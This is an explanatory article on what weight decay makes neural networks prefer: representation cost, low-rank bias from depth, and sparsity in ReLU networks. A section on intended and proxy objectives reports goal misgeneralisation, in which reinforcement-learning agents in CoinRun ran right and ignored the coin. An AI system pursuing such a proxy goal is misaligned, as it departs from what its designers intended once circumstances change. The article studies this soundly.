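# What weight decay makes neural networks prefer: low rank, sparsity, simplicity and the objectives they learn

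## What does it mean for weight decay to prefer one function over another?

Weight decay, a routine part of training neural networks, multiplies every weight (adjustable number) in the network by a factor slightly below one at each training step, alongside the update that corrects the network's errors. Practitioners use it mainly because it often improves performance on new data. Weight decay acts on the weights, but users care about the network's function, meaning the output it gives for each input. Theorists connect the two using the representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can produce a given function.

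### The penalty

A network is a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, where θ is the list of all its weights. It is built from neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on through further weights. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next. The number of layers (the depth) and the number of neurons per layer (the width) are part of the network's architecture. Neurons usually also have an adjustable constant, the bias. Practice varies on whether weight decay applies to biases (Parhi and Nowak, 2023, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*), and the small examples below have no biases.

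Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the training loss L, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on the training examples. Squared error is a typical choice. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, ∇L, and takes a small step the other way, with a step size α known as the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace the version with decay to work by Hanson and Pratt in 1988. Writing δ for the fraction removed at each step, the update is

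θ ← (1 − δ)θ − α∇L(θ).

Gradient descent takes the same steps if, instead of shrinking the weights directly, we add λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small positive number. The gradient of the added term is 2λθ, so an ordinary step on the new loss gives θ − α∇L − 2αλθ, which is (1 − 2αλ)θ − α∇L. This is the shrinking update with δ = 2αλ. (Many papers write the penalty as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which removes the 2.) Loshchilov and Hutter also prove that the two methods are not equivalent for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately. For plain gradient descent, though, weight decay means minimising L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where λ sets how much extra error on the data to accept for a given reduction in ‖θ‖².

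### From weights to functions

The smallest ReLU network has one input, one neuron and one output, and computes f(x) = v·max(0, wx). If w is positive, this equals vw·max(0, x), so only the product vw affects the output. If vw = 6, the weights could be v = 1 and w = 6, whose squares sum to 1 + 36 = 37. The weights 2 and 3 compute the same function with a sum of 13, and √6 and √6 compute it with a sum of 12. This is the minimum, because v² + w² = (v − w)² + 2vw, and the last term is always 12. The sum has no upper limit. For example, 0.01 and 600 also compute the function, with a sum of about 360,000. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use this neuron to argue that the size of the weights alone does not measure the complexity of the function.

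The smallest cost does belong to the function, given an architecture. The representation cost of f is

R(f) = min ‖θ‖² over all θ with f_θ = f,

and for the single neuron it is 2|vw|, here 12. (Strictly the definition needs an infimum, since weights may approach the smallest value without reaching it.)

Minimising loss plus penalty over weights is then the same problem as minimising loss plus λR(f) over functions. To see why, sort all possible weight settings into groups, one for each function. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so every setting in a group has the same loss, and the best member of the group is whichever has the smallest norm. Its penalty is λR(f). What remains is to pick the best group:

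min over θ of [L(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖²] = min over f of [L(f) + λR(f)].

*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) states the identity in this form for deep networks. For two functions f and g with the same training loss, "weight decay prefers f to g" therefore means that f has the lower representation cost.

A single training example illustrates the identity. Suppose the input is 1 and the desired output is 6, and let s = vw. In terms of the weights, we minimise (vw − 6)² + λ(v² + w²). In terms of the function, we minimise (s − 6)² + 2λs, which has its minimum at s = 6 − λ (for λ below 6). With λ = 0.1, the best function has slope 5.9, and v = w = √5.9 are optimal weights. The penalty makes the output slightly lower than the desired 6, and a smaller λ would shrink this error.

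The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a function depends on the architecture. If the model were simply f(x) = sx with one weight s, doubling the slope would quadruple this minimum, but in the neuron, where the slope is the product of two weights, it only doubles it. Jacot defines the minimum relative to a domain, because the weights need only reproduce f on the inputs under consideration. Width can also matter, and for networks of limited width *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) uses a version that counts only weight settings within the limit. Claims such as "weight decay prefers simple functions" are therefore incomplete unless they name an architecture.

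### Balance between layers

The penalty on the single neuron was smallest when v = w, and a similar result holds for any ReLU neuron in a network. ReLU is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number γ multiplies its output by γ. So if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights w by γ and divide its outgoing weights v by γ (both are now lists of numbers), the network still computes the same function. The neuron's share of the penalty becomes γ²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/γ², which reaches its minimum of 2‖v‖‖w‖ when the two terms are equal. *PathProx* (2022) states this as the Neural Balance Theorem: in the representation of a function with the smallest sum of squared weights, every homogeneous unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm.

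Whole layers inherit the balance. In a plain layered network, the incoming weights of one layer's neurons make up one weight matrix, and their outgoing weights make up the next. Add up the equality over all neurons in the layer and the two matrices have the same sum of squares. At a minimum, then, every layer carries an equal share of the squared norm, however many layers there are. (Where the penalty covers biases, a neuron's bias counts among its incoming weights.)

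A network can have every neuron balanced and still have a larger weight decay penalty than its function requires. For example, two balanced neurons with slopes 10 and −4 add up to slope 6 with a total penalty of 20 + 8 = 28, while one balanced neuron can compute the same function with a penalty of 12.

Without decay, training has no tendency to remove an imbalance. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) shows that gradient flow, which is gradient descent idealised to infinitely small steps, preserves the difference between the squared incoming and outgoing norms at every neuron. This is because the loss changes both squared norms at the same rate. A network that starts at (1, 6) and already fits the data stays there, with a difference of 35. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that, with decay, the difference in a network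 with one hidden layer shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is training time and the penalty is (λ/2)‖θ‖². Neither the data nor the rest of the network affects this rate. A difference of 35 falls to 1 after a time of about 1.8/λ.

Because weights can be rescaled without changing the function, the distance between two sets of weights is also a poor guide to how much their functions differ. For example, (1, 6) and (√6, √6) are far apart but give the same function.

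### Why the data do not settle the matter

Weight decay's preference among functions matters because the training data don't determine a single function. Suppose the training examples are the input 1 with output 6 and the input 2 with output 12. Both 6·max(0, x) and 6x are interpolants, meaning that they fit every training example exactly, but they differ for every negative input. At x = −1, the first gives 0 and the second gives −6.

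Weight decay distinguishes between the functions 6·max(0, x) and 6x. In a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and no biases, each neuron responds either to positive inputs or to negative ones. The function 6·max(0, x) has slope on only one side of zero, so one neuron is enough, and its minimum penalty is 12. The function 6x has slope on both sides, so it needs at least two neurons, and its minimum penalty is 24. Adding a direct connection from input to output that the penalty leaves out makes weight decay prefer 6x instead, even with the same data and the same decay. The minimum penalty for 6x falls to zero, while the one for 6·max(0, x) stays at 12.

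Machine learning researchers call whatever makes training choose one such function over another its inductive bias. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Some inductive biases exclude functions altogether. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn's *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a shopper who learns to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Allowing only a straight line between the good and bad regions excludes every function with a curved boundary. Weight decay instead leaves every function available and ranks them, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft inductive bias.

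The ranking of functions matters a lot for modern networks because their architecture rules out so few. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that image classifiers trained on randomly assigned labels, with no change to the training settings, still fitted the training set perfectly. They did no better than guessing on new images from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. An architecture that can fit noise can fit the real labels in a great many ways, most of them useless. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) concludes that training can be pictured as a search over essentially all functions, with a preference for those with small representation cost.

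Good scores on fresh test data also do not show which function a network has learned if those data resemble the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes predictors that performed equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently once deployed, in fields from medical imaging to language processing.

### Intended and proxy objectives

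The same ambiguity arises for systems that act. The intended objective is the goal designers have in mind when they train such a system. A proxy objective is a different goal that leads to the same, or nearly the same, behaviour during training. Human appetite is an example, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to want rich food. Wanting it served the evolutionary goal well enough while such food was scarce, but often doesn't now that supermarkets have made it plentiful.

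Their best-known experiment is similar. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train agents on a video game called CoinRun, where the only reward came from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward did not favour either goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

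Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe how it can arise in any learning system when two weight settings both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects of three colours and four shapes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Both results reflect inductive bias as a whole, and weight decay is only one possible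 source of it.

When a network that pursues a proxy and one that pursues the intended objective earn the same reward in training, weight decay favours whichever has the smaller weight norm. It can therefore push training either towards or away from the objective the designers intended.

### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about what weight decay selects: which function has the smallest weight decay penalty, whether training finds that function, and whether it is the intended function.

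The architecture and training data mathematically determine which function fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the two training examples above, in the network without biases or a direct connection, that function is 6·max(0, x), with a sum of 12.

Whether training reaches the function that weight decay prefers depends on the path the weights take. In this example it does, at least approximately. Neurons that respond only to negative inputs output zero on both training examples, so the loss on the data doesn't change their weights. Decay shrinks those weights towards zero, and the function flattens out for negative inputs. Without decay, the weights would keep their random starting values, and the function would keep whatever slope those values produced. Larger networks may not reach the preferred function. Xu and colleagues stress that proving sparse minimisers exist,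 meaning solutions that use few neurons, does not establish that gradient-based training reaches them. In their main experiment, with 200 neurons and four training points, the loss on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the function came close to the target only much later in a run of 80,000 epochs.

Whether the lowest-norm function is the wanted one depends on the task, which is outside the network. If the designers wanted 6x, the network in the example gives the wrong answer for every negative input, even though training succeeded completely. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the argument that low-norm functions should generalise because they are "simple". Classical learning theory, they argue, proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but no comparable theorem covers the low norm of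 an individual model. On their account, calling a low-norm function "simple" tacitly makes a substantive assumption about the task, which needs a separate defence.

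## Why does depth turn weight decay into a preference for low rank?

A single ReLU neuron multiplies two weights, and the smallest sum of squared weights that gives it a slope of s is 2s, compared with s² for a model with only one weight. More generally, if L weights in a row multiply to s, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal s^(1/L), which gives L·s^(2/L). (From here on, L is the number of layers, not the loss.) For a slope of 16, the smallest sum is 256 with one weight, 32 with two and 16 with four.

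For a single slope, the power 2/L changes little, because a steeper slope has a larger penalty than a gentler one at every depth. The power starts to matter when a function has several slopes, one for each direction of its input. When the power is low, one large slope has a smaller penalty than several moderate ones, so weight decay favours functions that respond to few directions. Theorists can prove this exactly for linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers.

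### Linear networks and singular values

A linear network computes f(x) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x, where each W is the weight matrix of one layer. The product of these matrices is a single matrix A, so the network computes f(x) = Ax however many layers it has. Changing the depth doesn't change which functions the network can compute, as long as every hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs or the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. So any effect of depth on what weight decay prefers must come from the representation cost.

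That penalty depends on the singular values of A. A matrix turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, which may be flat in some directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Equivalently, A = UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ scales coordinate i by σᵢ, and U rotates the result (either rotation may include a reflection). The rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values. The sum of the squared entries of A, written ‖A‖², equals the sum of its squared singular values.

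The matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, 1) multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 1 + x and the direction (1, −1) by 1 − x, so its singular values are |1 + x| and |1 − x|. At x = 0 both are 1 and the rank is two. At x = 1 they are 2 and 0, so the rank is one and the output depends only on the sum of the two inputs.

### The cost of a matrix

Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, prove that, under the width condition above,

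min (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²) over all W_L⋯W₁ = A equals L · Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L).

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm, defined for any p > 0 as (Σσᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p = 2/L. Earlier work on matrix factorisation used similar identities in the opposite direction. *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms* (2016) replaces a Schatten penalty that is hard to minimise with easier penalties on the factors of a product. A deep network's weight matrices are already factors of a product, so ordinary weight decay implicitly adds the Schatten penalty.

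One half of the proof constructs a network whose squared weights sum to this value. It starts from the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ and splits each σᵢ into L equal factors, one per layer. The first layer applies Vᵀ and then scales coordinate i by σᵢ^(1/L). Each middle layer scales it by the same factor, and the last layer does too before applying U. The product of the layers is A. Applying U or Vᵀ does not change a sum of squares, so each layer has squared norm Σσᵢ^(2/L), and the L layers together have LΣσᵢ^(2/L).

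The other half shows that no network does better. Suppose one layer sends all its output along a single direction and the next layer responds to only one direction. If the two directions coincide, the sizes of the layers multiply in full. If they are 60° apart, only half the signal gets through, and the weights must be larger to make up for it. The general statement is Hölder's inequality for Schatten quasi-norms, which Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, suspect underlies many of the published results on linear networks. For L layers it gives

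(Σσᵢ^(2/L))^(L/2) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

Now raise both sides to the power 2/L. The left side becomes Σσᵢ^(2/L), and the right side becomes the geometric mean of the L squared norms. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so

Σσᵢ^(2/L) ≤ (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)/L,

and multiplying by L gives the result. The two means are equal only when all the layers have the same norm, which is the balance between layers that every minimum-norm network shows.

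If the network has a single output, A is one row of numbers, and its only singular value is the row's Euclidean length. A longer row has a larger weight decay penalty at every depth, so adding layers never changes which of two functions has the smaller penalty. In a fully connected linear network, depth can therefore create a preference for low rank only if there are at least two inputs and two outputs.

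### From the nuclear norm to a count

With two layers, the cost is 2Σσᵢ, twice the sum of the singular values. This sum is called the nuclear norm, and statisticians have long used it as a manageable substitute for rank. It is manageable because it is convex, meaning that the nuclear norm of the midpoint between two matrices is never more than the average of their nuclear norms. For L above 2, the cost is no longer convex. Ongie and Parhi prove that the cost is also non-convex for ReLU networks with more than two layers, provided they have at least two inputs and two outputs.

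Depth favours low rank because it changes how fast the weight decay penalty falls as a singular value σ shrinks. With L layers, the rate is 2σ^(2/L − 1) per unit of reduction in σ. With one layer this is 2σ, which approaches zero as σ does, so weight decay shrinks small singular values without removing them. With two layers the rate is always 2. With four it is 2/√σ, which equals 1 at σ = 4 and 20 at σ = 0.01. The penalty then falls fastest for the smallest singular values, which matter least to the function's output.

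As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive σ and stays at 0 for σ = 0. With 100 layers, a singular value of 0.01 contributes about 0.91 to the sum and one of 100 about 1.10. The cost divided by L therefore approaches the rank. The total cost still contains the factor L, which, as Godfrey and colleagues point out, has the same effect as a larger decay coefficient.

At ordinary depths, the penalty depends on the size of the singular values as well as the rank. With four layers, a rank-one matrix with singular value 9 has a penalty of 12, while a rank-two matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 8. The formula also describes only the matrix with the smallest penalty. Training might not find that matrix, as *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) cautions, or might approach it far more slowly than the network fits the data, as Tan,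 Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*.

### Filling in a missing entry

The matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, 1) can serve as a small learning problem. Imagine two viewers and two films, with 1 for "liked" and −1 for "disliked". The first viewer liked the first film and the second viewer liked the second, and there are no other ratings. The diagonal entries are known, and we assume for now that the two unknown entries are equal. Every value of x fits the data exactly, so the penalty alone decides between them. For x between −1 and 1 the cost is L[(1 + x)^(2/L) + (1 − x)^(2/L)], which gives these values:

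| Layers | x = 0 | x = ±0.5 | x = ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.73 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.55 | 11.49 |

With one layer, the weight decay penalty is smallest at x = 0, which sets the missing ratings to a neutral 0 and gives the matrix full rank. With two layers, the penalty is 4 for every x from −1 to 1, so weight decay favors neither full rank nor rank one. With four layers, the penalty is 8 at x = 0 (the identity matrix) but 4√2, about 5.66, at x = 1 and x = −1, where the matrix has rank one. The penalty rises again beyond ±1, so weight decay now favors rank one.

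The table also shows that the penalty is no longer convex at four layers. The identity is halfway between the matrices with x = 1 and x = −1, but it has a higher penalty than either.

The four-layer solutions stay the same even if the unknown entries are allowed to differ. The singular values of a matrix add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries, here 2. When the power is below one, the penalty for a total of 2 is smallest when a single singular value makes up the whole total. This happens only for the matrices with x = 1 and x = −1.

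But those two matrices differ on every rating that nobody has observed. If x = 1, the viewers share the same taste and each would like the other's film, while if x = −1, their tastes are opposite. Changing the sign of the second row and then of the second column turns one matrix into the other without changing the known entries or the singular values. The minimum penalty for representing a matrix with a fully connected linear network depends only on its singular values, so it is the same for both completions at any depth. If we also observed that the first viewer liked the second film, only x = 1 would fit at the lowest penalty. Without that observation, something other than the penalty, such as the random starting weights, determines which completion the network learns.

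### Other ways to connect the layers

The preference for low rank depends on the layers being fully connected. Dai and colleagues work out the weight decay penalty for several other linear architectures that can all compute the same functions.

In a diagonal network, each hidden layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight and mixes nothing. Only the last layer combines the coordinates. Let β be the matrix the network computes and β⁽ⁱ⁾ its i-th column, which holds the effect of input i on all the outputs. The cost is

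L · Σᵢ ‖β⁽ⁱ⁾‖^(2/L).

The sum is now over inputs instead of the singular values in the fully connected formula, so a deep diagonal network favours functions that use few inputs. With one output and two layers, the sum is 2Σ|βᵢ|, the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to set coefficients to exactly zero.

A convolutional network slides a filter, a short list of weights, along its input and applies the same weights at every position. Such networks are common in image recognition. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a convolution does nothing to a wave except rescale and shift it. Seen in terms of frequencies, then, a convolutional network is a diagonal network. If β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, the cost is

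L · Σᵢ ‖β̂⁽ⁱ⁾‖^(2/L),

with one term for each frequency. This formula holds for filters as long as the input, which wrap around at its ends, followed by a fully connected last layer.

Consider a network with four inputs and one output. One function returns the first input. Another returns half the sum of all four. With two layers, their costs are:

| Function | Fully connected | Diagonal | Convolutional |
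|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half the sum | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first function uses one input but all four frequencies, and the second uses all four inputs but one frequency. With four layers, the gap grows from 2 versus 4 to 4 versus about 11.3. If the only training example is the input (1, 1, 0, 0) with output 1, both functions fit it. Between these two, a diagonal network favours the first and a convolutional network favours the second. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the first function outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

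Image networks usually have several channels (for example, one for each colour), and the penalties then combine. Godfrey and colleagues show that such a linear network has a separate matrix for each frequency, and that its penalty is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over all the singular values of these matrices. This penalty favours few frequencies and low rank within each.

Godfrey and colleagues used this to predict how real image classifiers behave. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, or gradual changes in brightness. In a one-layer linear model, weight decay multiplies the response to each frequency by about τ/(τ + λ), where τ measures how much the training images vary at that frequency and λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 1, the model keeps 90% of its response to a frequency with τ = 9 and about 9% of its response to one with τ = 0.1. They expected a network's sensitivity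 to match the frequencies in its training images more closely with either more depth or stronger decay.

They tested this on nonlinear networks, using ordinary images and copies with the low frequencies filtered out. In stacks of full-size convolutions with ReLUs between them, the prediction held for both depth and decay. For VGG, a standard image architecture, the effect of depth on ordinary images was unclear. Networks trained on filtered images also stayed sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which the theory does not explain. The linear formulas seem fairly reliable for networks built much like the linear ones, and less reliable for others.

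The predictions could also fail in networks with residual connections, which let a signal bypass some of the layers. Dai and colleagues had studied a linear version of these networks, which adds together paths of different lengths. When a function's slopes are very small, its weight decay penalty approaches the penalty for using only the shortest path. When they are very large, it approaches the penalty for using only the longest. For instance, a slope of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01 along a path of one layer and about 1.26 along a path of four. A slope of 100 has a penalty of 10,000 along the short path and only 40 along the long one. So a residual network with many layers can still behave like a shallow one for functions with small slopes, with little or no preference for low rank.

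This mechanism can produce only certain penalties. For linear networks with one output, paths of equal length and no shared weights, Dai and colleagues prove that some architecture gives a penalty on Σ|βᵢ|^p exactly when 2/p is a whole number. For example, p can be 1, 2/3 or 1/2, but not 3/4. No such network yields the elastic net, a common statistical penalty combining the sum of the absolute values of β's entries with the length of β. They warn that nonlinear models may behave very differently.

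### Rank and performance on new data

A preference for low rank may help a network on new data, because a low-rank matrix has fewer free parameters and so should take fewer examples to learn. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 numbers determine it.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) makes this precise with generalisation bounds, which are upper limits, valid with high probability, on the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss on new data from the same source. For a very deep linear classifier with d inputs and C outputs, the number of examples needed to make the gap small grows roughly as (C + d) times the rank, ignoring logarithmic factors. At finite depth, the average squared norm per layer largely replaces the rank. Weight decay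 reduces this quantity, so in the linear case a smaller penalty directly gives a tighter bound.

The proof splits the singular values at a threshold. If the Schatten quasi-norm is small, only a few can lie above the threshold, and the proof handles these by counting free parameters. There may be many below it, but they are all small, and a standard norm-based argument covers them. Ledent and colleagues then choose the threshold that gives the best total. Because of this split, a matrix with many tiny singular values benefits even if none is exactly zero.

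They extend the bounds to nonlinear networks, using the rank of each weight matrix. For a network of width W and depth L whose matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed grows as W·r·L², compared with W²·L² for a bound based on counting weights. At width 1,000 and rank 10, the first quantity is 100 times smaller. Older bounds that multiply the norms of the layers can be much worse. If each matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest are zero, one such bound grows as r^L, which is ten billion for rank 10 and ten layers.

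The bounds are tighter when the weight matrices have low rank, but they don't prove that training will produce such matrices. They also limit only the gap between training and test error, so a low-rank model that fits the training data badly will probably do about as badly on new data.

If the new data resemble the old, neither a small gap nor a good test score shows which function a network has learned. In the film example, the completions with x = 1 and x = −1 both have no gap on data that cover only the two known ratings.

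## Which functions are cheap for a network with one hidden layer?

A linear network's function has no bends, but ReLUs add them. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the weight decay penalty measures roughly how much the function bends in total, regardless of how many bends there are or how many directions they face. The function that fits the data with the smallest penalty may therefore use many more neurons than necessary, or depend on every direction of the input when one would be enough.

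### From squares to absolute values

With d inputs, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x − bᵢ),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, bᵢ is its bias and c is a constant. For now, suppose that the penalty covers the weights but not the biases.

Neuron i adds ‖wᵢ‖² + vᵢ² to the penalty. Rescaling the neuron can reduce this to 2|vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ without changing the function, as in the single-neuron example. We can then describe the neuron by a direction uᵢ of length one and a single weight aᵢ = vᵢ‖wᵢ‖. After rescaling the bias to match, the network becomes

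f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, uᵢ·x − bᵢ), with penalty 2Σᵢ|aᵢ|.

The squares have turned into absolute values, as in the lasso. Statisticians call this an ℓ1 penalty.

Under an ℓ1 penalty, splitting a neuron doesn't change the penalty. One neuron with a = 2 has a penalty of 4, and so do 100 neurons with a = 0.02 each. If the 100 neurons bend at different places, the function curves gradually instead of turning sharply, and the penalty is still 4. Cancellation does increase the penalty, as with the earlier pair of neurons with slopes 10 and −4.

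Since adding neurons need not increase the penalty, theorists often allow any number of them and restrict only the sum of squared weights. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) studies this setting. No finite ReLU network computes a smooth curve exactly, so the paper defines the curve's representation cost as the smallest penalty among networks within a distance ε of the curve, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

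### One input

When there is only one input, a neuron can face right, like max(0, x − b), or left, like max(0, b − x). In both cases its slope rises by one at b, so a neuron with weight a changes the slope of f by a there. The sum of all the |aᵢ| therefore can't be less than the total absolute change in the slope of f, which is ∫|f″|. For a function made of straight pieces, this is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks.

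The slopes of f at the two ends give another lower bound on Σ|aᵢ|. A right-facing neuron with weight a has slope 0 at the far left and a at the far right, while a left-facing one has slopes −a and 0. The sum of f's slopes at the two ends is therefore the total weight of the right-facing neurons minus that of the left-facing ones, and its absolute value can't exceed Σ|aᵢ|.

Savarese and colleagues prove that a network can always reach the larger of the two bounds, at least in the limit of infinite width. The representation cost is therefore

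R(f) = 2·max(∫|f″|, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|).

The paper's formula lacks the factor 2 because its penalty is half the sum of squared weights. With the factor included, the formula matches the penalties found earlier by counting neurons for two functions. For 6·max(0, x), both terms inside the maximum are 6, so the penalty is 12. For 6x, which never bends, ∫|f″| is 0, but the slopes at the two ends add up to 12, so the penalty is 24. If the network also has an unpenalised direct connection from input to output, the term with the end slopes disappears and only 2∫|f″| remains.

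### Equal penalties, different predictions

Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, with kinks at x = 1 and x = 2. Two neurons compute this function as max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2). The single neuron 2·max(0, x − 1.5), which has one kink at x = 1.5, also fits all four points.

The slope rises from 0 to 2 in both functions, so ∫|f″| = 2 and the penalty is 4. No interpolant has a smaller penalty, because the slope must rise by at least 2 to average 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. But the two functions' predictions differ at x = 1.5, where the one with two kinks gives 0.5 and the one with a single kink gives 0.

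Infinitely many other solutions have the same penalty. One follows the curve (x − 1)² between x = 1 and x = 2, joining the flat piece on its left and the straight piece on its right without a kink. It needs infinitely many neurons and predicts 0.25 at x = 1.5. For every value from 0 to 0.5, some interpolant with a penalty of 4 predicts that value at x = 1.5. A low norm therefore doesn't imply few kinks, and here the penalty doesn't determine the function between the second and third points.

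Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the points with straight lines always gives a minimiser, provided the slopes beyond the first and last points are chosen well. They also trained two networks, one with 20 neurons and one with 100, on the same ten points with very weak decay. Both networks reached the smallest possible penalty but learned different functions. In one region, for example, the slope changed gradually in one network and abruptly in the other.

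### Penalising the biases

Including the biases in the penalty can break the tie between these functions. A neuron with incoming weight w and a kink at position τ has a bias of size |wτ|. With the bias included, the neuron's incoming weights have length √(w² + w²τ²), which is |w|√(1 + τ²), so a kink adds more to the penalty the further it lies from zero.

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, work out the representation cost for this case. With one input and a free linear part, it is

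R(f) = 2∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx.

For the functions above, this gives:

| Function | Neurons | Prediction at 1.5 | Penalty without biases | Penalty with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.30 |
| Curve from 1 to 2 | infinitely many | 0.25 | 4 | 7.24 |
| Kink at 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7.21 |

The function with a single kink now has the smallest penalty of all interpolants. In every tied function, the average position of the bending is 1.5, and because the factor √(1 + x²) is convex, spreading the bending around that point raises the penalty.

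Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is always unique when the penalty covers the biases. It also has as few kinks as any interpolant, provided that the path made by joining neighbouring points with straight lines does not keep turning the same way along any run of six or more consecutive points. They give an example with six points where the minimiser has more kinks than necessary. Data from a smooth curve such as a parabola can easily contain long runs that turn the same way.

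The preference for a single kink can also be very weak. In the table, the penalties that include biases differ by about 1%. Moving all four points 100 units to the right shrinks the difference in penalty between two kinks and one from 0.09 to less than a millionth, because √(1 + x²) is almost straight that far from zero. If biases aren't penalized, moving the data doesn't change the difference.

In an experiment with 200 neurons, Boursier and Flammarion obtained a function with two kinks, the fewest possible for their data, when the penalty covered the biases. When it didn't, the kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth in one place and had an extra kink in another. With small random starting weights, however, the function had few kinks whether or not the penalty covered the biases. They attribute this to gradient descent, which updates biases in the same way as weights and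 so tends to keep both small even without a penalty. They also say it remains unclear whether having fewer kinks improves performance on new data. The four points in the example don't show that 0 is a better prediction than 0.5.

### Several inputs

A neuron's output bends along a hyperplane, the set of points where u·x = b. This is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The representation cost of a function with many inputs depends on how much the function bends along each hyperplane. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* finds this with the Radon transform.

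The Radon transform of f, written 𝓡f(u, b), is the integral of f over the hyperplane with direction u and offset b. Medical scanners use the same operation when they measure the body's total density along many lines with X-rays and reconstruct an image from the results. The transform is useful for studying neural networks because each hyperplane corresponds to one possible neuron (or to two that face opposite ways).

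The resulting measure is the R-norm. For an odd number of inputs d and a function that is smooth enough and fades away at large distances, it is

‖f‖_R = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) · ∫∫ |∂^(d+1)𝓡f(u, b)/∂b^(d+1)| db du.

The formula integrates f over each hyperplane and takes the (d + 1)th derivative of the result with respect to the hyperplane's offset. It then adds up the absolute value of this derivative over all offsets and directions. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, so the integral is the value of f at that point and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. The paper also gives a more general definition that covers even d and functions with kinks.

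The R-norm doesn't penalize linear parts and counts half the squared weights, so the weight decay penalty is twice the R-norm. For an ordinary network whose neurons all bend along different hyperplanes, the R-norm is Σ|aᵢ|, so we don't need the transform.

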